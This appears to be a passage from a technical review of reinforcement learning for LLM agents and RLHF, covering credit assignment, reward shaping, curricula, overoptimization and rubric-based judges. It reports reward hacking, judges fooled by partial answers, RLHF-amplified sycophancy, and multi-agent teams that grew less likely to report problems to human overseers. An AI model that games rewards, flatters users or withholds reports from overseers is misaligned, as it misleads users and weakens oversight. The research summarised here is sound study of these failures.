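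| Success per step | 20 steps: rollouts that succeed | 20 steps: groups of eight with no success | 40 steps: rollouts that succeed | 40 steps: groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 3% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 35% | 1.5% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 91% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate about as much as doubling the error rate per step. Sampling more attempts per group helps only to a limited extent. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 0.8 probability of completing each one, 48% of groups of 64 attempts would still contain no success.

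Many real tasks allow more recovery from mistakes than this. If a model makes a bad edit to the calendar library, a test fails and the model can try again. But an agent that cancels the wrong airline booking may be unable to restore it.

### Returns and credit

The *return* from step t is the total reward from that step onward, with later rewards discounted by γ:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With an outcome reward, nearly all of these terms are zero. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the last token the model writes receives the reward R, and every earlier token receives 0. If γ is 1, the return is R at every step, whether the model was fixing the bug or opening the wrong file. A smaller γ favors late steps over early ones, whether or not they were more useful. At γ = 0.9, the first turn of a 64-turn rollout would have a return of 0.0013R.

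Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines an action's credit as a difference between two expected rewards:

credit = E[R | this action] − E[R | an alternative action]

Both expectations start from the same state. For the calendar bug, a researcher could save the container before the third command, then run the task to the end eight times with that command and eight times with another. If six attempts succeed with the original command and two with the alternative, the original command's estimated credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

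Doing this for every command would take far more compute than the original rollout, and it requires a true copy of the container. Zhang shows that a text record of the attempt may not be enough even to tell whether an action helped or hurt, because the result can depend on something the record leaves out.

Longer tasks make it harder to reward the right actions. According to Zhang, a written solution to a math problem runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while agents often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 turns or more. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 causes a failure, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

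### One reward for every token

The simplest approach is to accept this problem and give every token t in rollout i the same advantage, as basic GRPO does:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ

Mistakes in assigning credit partly cancel out over many rollouts, but they add noise. Zhang estimates that the variance of this noise grows in proportion to the number of turns, so a long task needs many more rollouts than a short one to give an equally clear signal.

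Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested this approach on teams of up to nine agents. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. The reward for rollout i adds up everything the team earns, without discounting:

Rᵢ = Σₖ Σₜ rᵢ,ₖ,ₜ

Here k indexes the agents and t indexes their tokens. Every token from every agent gets the same advantage, so an agent that does excellent work on a failed project receives the same penalty as the agent that caused the failure.

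Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of the 16. Each score is an average across four limits on team size. The share of rollouts in which agents reviewed each other's work also rose, from 40% to 67%, although none of the listed rewards is specifically for reviewing.

This is good evidence that a shared reward can be enough, but Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with separate credit for each agent, so it isn't evidence that a shared reward works best. Kimi K2.5's developers instead trained only the coordinating agent and froze the others, citing ambiguous credit and instability.

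Avalon-M1 also had favorable training conditions. Each update began with 200 groups of 16 rollouts, which helps average out noise. Many of its environments give rewards during the task, and the researchers added penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer agents than allowed. The result is therefore stronger evidence for sharing credit than for waiting until the end to give a reward.

A shared reward can also fail to encourage behavior that doesn't affect the score. During training, the agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing rewarded such reports, but they didn't test that explanation.

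### Rewards for each turn

Separate rewards for each turn can provide a signal even when every rollout fails. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried them on Tau-Bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. A program compared each tool call with a list of reference actions. In the first version, an exact match earned 1, a lookup 0.3, a database change not on the list 0.1, and an error −0.1.

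The advantage of turn k in a rollout of K turns combined these rewards with the final outcome:

Aᵢ,ₖ = Aᵢ(outcome) + Σ Aᵢ,ₗ(turn), for l from k to K − 1

Each turn's own advantage comes from comparing its reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other rollouts. Turn k also gets credit for the turns that follow it, since it may have made them possible. The results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

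| Training method | Reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.0% |
| GRPO | Outcome only | 54.0% |
| Turn-level method | Outcome only | 68.0% |
| Turn-level method | Outcome and first version of turn rewards | 54.0% |
| Revised turn-level method | Outcome and recalibrated turn rewards | 69.5% |

Modecrua and colleagues conclude that badly designed turn rewards can lower performance by up to 14 points, but the rewards account for only about four of those points. They attribute the other 70% of the gap to a different learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update.

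The two outcome-only runs are also 14 points apart. Without turn rewards, the formula above gives every turn the same outcome advantage as GRPO, so this difference presumably comes from other settings too. One run lasted 480 steps and the other 60. The best result, 69.5%, beats the outcome-only 68.0% by three attempts out of 200, which is well within the noise.

The recalibration method is more useful than the headline comparison. The researchers collected rollouts and checked how often each kind of action occurred in successes and failures. Lookups were equally common in both, so they reduced the reward for lookups to 0. They also lowered the reward for unlisted database changes from 0.1 to −0.1. Anyone planning to use turn rewards can run the same check before training.

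*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) also found no clear benefit. It compared one advantage per rollout with one per turn on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The turn-level version scored 33.00 on multi-turn tasks, compared with 35.62 for the whole-rollout version. It converted each turn's reward r into an advantage as follows:

A = (r + 1)/2 if r ≥ 0, and (r − 1)/2 if r < 0

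A neutral turn with a reward of 0 thus gets an advantage of +0.5, while a reward of −0.01 gives about −0.5. The paper calls this design naive, and the design's failure is weak evidence against turn rewards in general. Turn rewards worked better in the VAGEN experiments on visual tasks, described earlier, which were helped by a simulator that supplied the objects' true positions.

### Learned step graders

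When no program can score a step, a developer can train a model to do it. Such a model is called a *process reward model* (PRM). One way to get training labels is to continue from a step K times and record the average final reward:

V(s) ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, a method that labels a reasoning step correct if enough of its continuations reach the right answer. This is practical in mathematics, where a continuation needs only the text so far. For an agent, the sandbox would have to be restored before each continuation, and running eight continuations from each of 40 turns would add 320 partial rollouts.

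Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, used a cheaper method that requires only the final rewards. Their grader assigns each step a score r̂ₜ between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the grader so that the scores in each of M rollouts add up to the true outcome:

loss = (1/M) Σᵢ (Σₜ r̂ᵢ,ₜ − Rᵢ)²

This formula's weakness is that it constrains only the sum of the step scores. In a successful two-step rollout, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.1 and 0.9. The grader can learn which step mattered only from rollouts where the steps appear in other combinations.

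PPO has long had something similar in its *value network*, which predicts the future reward from each state. Li and colleagues give the formula for the step-by-step signal and the advantage that PPO builds from it:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ controls how much later signals count. Suppose the value network first predicts a 30% chance that the model will fix the calendar bug, then 60% once the model finds the faulty condition. With γ = 1, finding it gives δ = 0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, even though the environment has given no reward yet. This may partly explain why PPO did so much better than GRPO on the Super Mario level described earlier. The method depends on accurate predictions, which are hard to learn for long and varied text.

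Other methods avoid a learned grader by comparing rollouts more closely. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) mentions GiGPO, which calculates an action's advantage by comparing it with other actions taken from the same state. This suits environments where rollouts often pass through the same state, but rollouts in a large code repository may soon have little in common.

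If a rollout's value is the sum of its step scores, a model can raise it by adding easy, safe steps. Zhang describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest future score instead. Four steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 sum to 2.8. Adding another easy step that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 3.7, but the minimum stays at 0.1 until the model fixes the bad step.

### Partial credit for sub-goals

Some tasks have milestones that are easy to define. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a competition problem of counting the integer pairs (x, y), both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two lines. They contain 67 and 51 integer points in this range and share one, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

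A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved this problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the right answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. In another run, an LLM judge rewarded five parts of the solution, giving more for later parts, and the rate reached 92.2%.

This shows how much partial credit can help when a complete solution is rare. It doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same problem. They could also write an unusually accurate grader, since they had only one solution to break down.

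Partial credit can raise a model's reward without teaching it to solve the problem. In the same paper, Clay and colleagues trained one version of the model to avoid the correct answer before reinforcement learning began. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it solved the problem in none of the 128 test attempts.

In a simpler experiment, the task was to produce a particular movie quote. A reward for getting close raised a small model's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for a reward that required the exact words. But when the model had already learned the quote, the exact reward gave the better final result. The reward for getting close gave near misses almost as much as the correct quote, so fixing the last few errors added little to the model's reward.

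When a coding task gives partial credit for passing tests, it matters which tests earn credit. In the calendar task, the test for the year 2100 fails at first and must be made to pass, while the tests for 2000 and 2024 already pass and must keep passing. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a model gets 2/3 for submitting the untouched code, and also 2/3 for a fix that repairs 2100 but breaks 2000. Giving credit only for the test that originally failed, and only if the other two still pass, reduces both rewards to zero.

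### The shaping theorem

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can change which behavior earns the most. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example with a bicycle. The rider starts at position 1 and has to pass through positions 2, 3 and 4 to reach a goal. Each move between positions subtracts 1 from the total reward, and the final move to the goal adds 100. With no discounting, the direct route earns 100 − 3 = 97.

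Now suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward between positions. The direct route earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. But the rider can also go from position 1 to position 2 for a reward of 2 and return for a reward of −1. Each round trip earns 1, so making ten of them before taking the direct route brings the total to 116. With no time limit, the rider earns the most by repeating the round trip forever and never reaching the goal.

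In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following bonus to each move from s to the next state s′:

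F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are best with this bonus as without it. On the bicycle track, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A forward move then earns a bonus of 3 and a backward move loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 in total, as it did originally.

The reason is that the potentials in the middle cancel. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

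γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All rollouts of a task start in the same state, s₀. If they also end in a state with potential 0, the bonuses change every total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even if the potential is badly wrong.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy earn the most reward. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check.

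Sub-goals fit naturally into this form. In one of the 1999 examples, an agent on a grid has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five sub-goals. After n of them, the potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps the whole task takes. Each completed sub-goal raises the potential by t/5. If the agent could undo a sub-goal, it would lose the same amount, so repeatedly undoing and redoing it would bring no profit.

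The theorem is harder to apply to language-model training because rollouts often end in different states, for example when some reach the turn limit. Suppose the potential is the share of sub-goals completed and keeps its value when the rollout ends. A rollout that stops at 80% then retains a reward of 0.8, which is ordinary partial credit and can change the best policy. To keep the guarantee, the environment has to set the potential to 0 whenever a rollout ends.

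The other complication is that correct shaping may have no effect on GRPO. With γ = 1, every rollout in a group receives the same total bonus, so the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Shaping of this kind can only help an algorithm that takes the timing of rewards into account, such as PPO or a method with turn-level advantages.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a closely related reward to train a search model. After each search, another model answers the question from the evidence so far, and a grader gives the answer a score s. The reward for turn t is the change in that score:

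rₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

A search that adds nothing useful gets a reward of about 0. The rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the method divides the outcome among the turns instead of adding a new goal.

The theorem does not cover how quickly a model learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the environment's rewards. A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can still misdirect a short training run.

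### Starting with shorter tasks

A curriculum changes the order or length of tasks instead of the reward. If a model completes each step with probability 0.8, it completes a five-step task 33% of the time, and only 4% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If practice on such tasks raises the per-step probability to 0.9, a 20-step task becomes learnable too, provided the skill carries over to the longer task.

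Zarov and colleagues applied a version of this idea to Avalon-M1 by raising the time limit from two hours to just over five during training. Cutting off a task early would normally leave nothing to reward, so they favored environments that can score unfinished work, for example by a trading account's value or the share of software tests passed. They didn't systematically measure whether the shorter early rollouts made training more efficient.

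They also adjusted which environments the model practiced in. The probability of choosing environment i was

p(i) = exp(|gᵢ|/τ) / Σⱼ exp(|gⱼ|/τ)

where gᵢ is the recent trend in the environment's average reward and τ controls how strongly the choice favors large trends. Because the formula uses the size of the trend and ignores its direction, the model practiced more where it was improving and also where it was getting worse.

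Individual tasks came up too rarely to show a trend, since training used only about 30,500 of 2.2 million. For these, the software looked at the size of the advantages in the most recent groups. A group in which every rollout had the same reward counted as 0. The software then ranked the tasks and chose among them as follows:

P(i) = 0.95 × P_score(i) + 0.05 × P_age(i)

P_score is proportional to 1/rank, so the top task is twice as likely to come up as the second. P_age favors tasks the model hasn't seen for a long time, in case they have become more useful.

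### Whether step rewards speed up learning

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states two common views, that step-by-step signals speed up learning and that sparse rewards, which come rarely or only at the end, are harder to hack. The evidence for the first view is fairly good, as long as learning speed is judged separately from final performance.

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different rewards for an agent that turns crystals to a target orientation. The agent isn't a language model, but the researchers trained it five times with each kind of reward, which few language-model experiments do. It learned faster when rewarded for moving in the right direction, but eventually performed just as well with a reward only for reaching the target and a constant penalty per step.

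Zhang cites a reported 3.4-fold gain in training efficiency for language models from SPRO. This method estimates how much credit a reasoning step deserves by removing the step and measuring how much less likely a correct answer becomes. The movie-quote and competition-problem experiments suggest that the benefit can be even larger when the model almost never succeeds at first.

Faster learning can still lead to a worse model. Liu and colleagues warn that inaccurate step rewards may conflict with the actual outcome, push training in the wrong direction and lower the final performance. Their solution was to use the two kinds of reward for different purposes:

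1. Train a copy of the model on step rewards for a short period.
2. Let the copy attempt the tasks and save its rollouts.
3. Replace the step rewards in those rollouts with the actual outcomes.
4. Train the main model on outcomes only, with seven eighths of each batch from its own rollouts and one eighth from the saved ones.

The copy finds successful rollouts that the main model might miss, and errors in the step grader no longer enter the main model's reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this improved the success rate over GRPO by 5.7% on simulated household tasks and by 5.5% on a shopping task. Each update used the same number of rollouts as the baseline, but the method also has to train and run the copy, so the comparison doesn't show that it's better for the same total compute.

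### Whether outcome rewards are harder to game

The argument for the second view is that each added reward gives the model another way to earn points without doing the task. Kolavi and colleagues similarly describe rewards checked by a program as hard to game.

A direct test gives this view little support. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared a reward for passing all of a coding task's tests with partial credit for the share passed. Reward hacking spread slightly later with partial credit, the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end, both rewards had led to almost the same amount of hacking. Both relied on the same tests, so a model that could cheat one could cheat the other. The experiment didn't cover rewards for separate behaviors, such as citing sources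 or using few searches.

Verma found serious trouble with those. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a document collection. Part of the reward was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far the answer's words overlap with the correct answer. Four other parts dealt with behavior:

B = w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The other terms penalize many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls, and the weights w set their importance. At first, Verma simply added everything together:

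reward = F1 + B

This worked for several hundred steps. At step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was high, at about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The model's answers looked carefully researched but were wrong more often. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

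Adjusting the weights would not have removed the underlying problem, since a wrong answer could still earn points for behavior. Verma instead made those points depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The effect is easiest to see when the behavior score B is 0.4:

| F1 | Simple sum | Reward that depends on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
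| 1 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

A completely wrong answer no longer earns any reward for good behavior, but the formula also cancels penalties on wrong answers. If B is −0.4 because the model searched twenty times, a wrong answer still scores 0, the same as after one search.

After later experiments, Verma credited the correction more with improving the quality of training than with preventing collapse. A run with the simple sum did not collapse when Verma kept Clip-Cov, a separate technique for stabilizing training, but it performed worse than the run with the corrected reward. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two evaluations of the final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not explained the difference. The final model ranked first among its versions in both evaluations.

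The run that rewarded only correctness also collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. The model had begun searching far more than it needed to, without becoming more accurate. Verma's explanation is that a single reward stops providing a signal once the model has learned what it can from it, while several different rewards rarely all stop at the same time. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few runs.

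The agent often failed on questions that required several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 points, so it makes sense to check such limits before redesigning a reward.

Making other rewards depend on correctness also can't help a model that is almost never correct, as Verma points out. With a pass-or-fail score, a model with an 80% chance of completing each step of a 20-step task would earn no reward for good behavior in about 99 of every 100 rollouts. Such a model first needs fine-tuning, partial credit or easier tasks.

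## Using environments for research on human feedback

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons. The environment needs no sandbox, database or tools, so a researcher can easily change one part at a time.

### An environment with one step

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the setup behind OpenAI's InstructGPT as an environment in which each rollout consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

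The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score, r(x, y). Its training usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%. Training makes the choices that people actually made more probable by minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

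*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. For one post, the reward model gave 2.87 to one model's summary and 1.35 to another's. The difference is 1.52, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁵²), or about 82%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is about 0.2. If the person prefers the other one, the loss is about 1.7, and a training step would move the two scores closer together.

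Adding 10 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score of 2.87 means nothing on its own. Huang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The probabilities are also rough, since their largest reward models picked the summary people preferred in only about 69% of held-out comparisons.

A policy trained on this score alone may drift toward strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀:

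J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much more probable the policy's answers are than under the starting model. Huang and colleagues set β, the penalty's coefficient, to 0.05. If training has made a summary 1,000 times as probable, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35, which lowers a score of 2.87 to about 2.5.

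### What a fixed environment makes it possible to compare

A researcher can compare two algorithms by using each to train the same starting model on the same prompts with the same reward model. *GOPO* (2026) compared GRPO this way with a method that uses the ranking of rewards instead of their sizes. After 175 steps, the ranking method had matched the validation reward that GRPO reached at the end of training, and an LLM judge preferred its answers to the final GRPO model's 52% of the time. This suggests that the ranking method reaches about the same quality faster, at least for that 4-billion-parameter model and reward model.

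*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) made a much larger comparison, mostly of variants of *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the starting model. Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each with the same model and data, and none was significantly better than the original. The best was 4.1 points ahead, but with so many comparisons, that could easily be luck.

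Rankings also changed with model size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a DPO variant called SimPO scored 38.7% on grade-school math, compared with 49.1% for plain DPO. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. The preference pairs came from a model's own attempts at math problems, so these results may not hold for human preferences, but they are a good reason to test an algorithm at more than one size.

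A researcher can also keep the algorithm fixed and replace the reward model. Checking only how often each reward model agrees with people on a fixed set of answers can give the wrong ranking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes a judge that works from a checklist. It was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of such agreement, but it trained better policies.

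A fixed environment also helps researchers trace side effects, such as longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) found that the average answer grew from 278 characters to 637 after PPO training. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but answers were limited to 300 tokens, so it presumably means characters.) Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the average to 570. Most of the growth therefore came from the reward model's higher scores for long answers rather than from PPO itself.

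*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, is a more serious side effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain it with the policy that would maximize the penalized objective exactly:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.1 higher than every correction. With β = 0.05, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model agrees 76% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time at first, the rate would rise to about 7%. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among the people who compare answers can make the model agree with mistakes much more often.

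Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief by just enough to keep such agreement from increasing. In the example, the penalty would be 0.1. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which may be hard when the user only hints at the belief. In their experiments, reward models often favored agreement, and the language models' behavior shifted in the direction expected from this bias.

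### Measuring over-optimization

A reward model is only an estimate of human preferences, so a policy can raise its score without giving people better answers. When further training makes the answers worse, researchers call it *over-optimization*. Measuring it directly would take a great many human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

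1. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices.
4. They optimized a policy for a proxy's score and recorded the gold score as well.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They fitted separate curves for reinforcement learning and for *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

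Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β (not the penalty weight above) describes the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000.

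Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The commonly used KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the effect was much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

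Later work reused the design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested whether combining several reward models reduces over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. Over-optimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it, and may have made it worse.

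### Reproducing OpenAI's summaries

In 2020, OpenAI used human comparisons to train models to summarize Reddit posts, but outsiders found its methods hard to repeat. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole process with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four random seeds. They then used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Larger trained models did better, and GPT-3.5 picked the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time.

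Much of the paper covers details that short descriptions of RLHF omit. For example, the reward model's score is valid only at the end-of-text token, so a summary without that token has no valid reward. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which also trained the policy to finish within the length limit.

Two of the runs with the smallest model show over-optimization outside Gao and colleagues' artificial setup. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward. Even after the penalty, they earned more reward than the other runs. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and many consisted of words run together without spaces. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 77% for the largest, which may explain why the KL penalty didn't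 prevent over-optimization in these two runs.

### Simulated annotators

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues used language models instead of people to compare answers. AlpacaFarm has 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts. During training, it reverses a quarter of their choices at random to imitate how people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments.

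The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. To see whether the simulator also led to the right conclusions, Dubois and colleagues trained and tested models once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across 11 systems, including five existing models that they only tested. For the six that they also trained, the correlation was 0.94, and only one pair of adjacent systems switched places.

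The random errors were necessary to reproduce over-optimization. One GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the mixed group did, but models trained on its choices did not over-optimize. A researcher using that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it can with human feedback.

However, a simulator can predict which method works best without producing a good model. People preferred the PPO model trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated feedback to a reference model 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44%. The rate was 50% with GPT-4's more consistent feedback and 55% with human feedback. AlpacaFarm is therefore more useful for choosing a method, which a developer can then apply to human comparisons, than for training the final model.

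### Rubrics and LLM judges as rewards

Developers increasingly want to train models for long reports and conversations, where one overall preference gives little guidance. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) gives the example of a refund, where a program can confirm that the money was returned but not that the agent treated the customer well. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which sells tools for this kind of training.

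A rubric divides such a judgment into smaller ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight w, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. An LLM judge sets g to 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and to 0 otherwise:

R = (Σ w g, for desirable criteria + Σ |w| (1 − g), for undesirable criteria) / Σ |w|

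Suppose the question is about a child's fever. Naming the warning signs is worth 5, saying when to call a doctor is worth 3, and recommending aspirin is worth −2. An answer that names the warning signs, doesn't mention a doctor and doesn't recommend aspirin gets (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the answer also said "get help if you're worried", a careless judge that accepted this as advice on when to call a doctor would give it 1.0.

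To find out how much such mistakes matter, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in another, with the same training settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

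| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits during training that the whole panel rejected | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

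With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. The last row counts criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. Some of these credits are ordinary judging errors, so the increase during training is more informative than the starting level. The model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

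Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or mentioned something related but different. A developer can reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting a criterion that requires two things into two criteria.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After training on medical questions with the strong judge, a panel of models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

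The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It's easy to list facts that an answer should mention, but hard to list every way it could be misleading or too long. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each setup only once.

They found a promising signal for when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less probable the same answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop without paying for a panel.

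### When the stricter judge is fooled too

A panel or a gold judge is useful only if the policy can't also fool it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen models learned to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

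The two kinds of judge were almost equally good on a fixed set of answers. Agreement with the gold judge was 87.8 out of 100 for a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and 89.3 for an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. But policies trained with the judges without reasoning came close to the maximum score from those judges, while their gold scores eventually fell. Using larger judges only delayed the decline. Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge.

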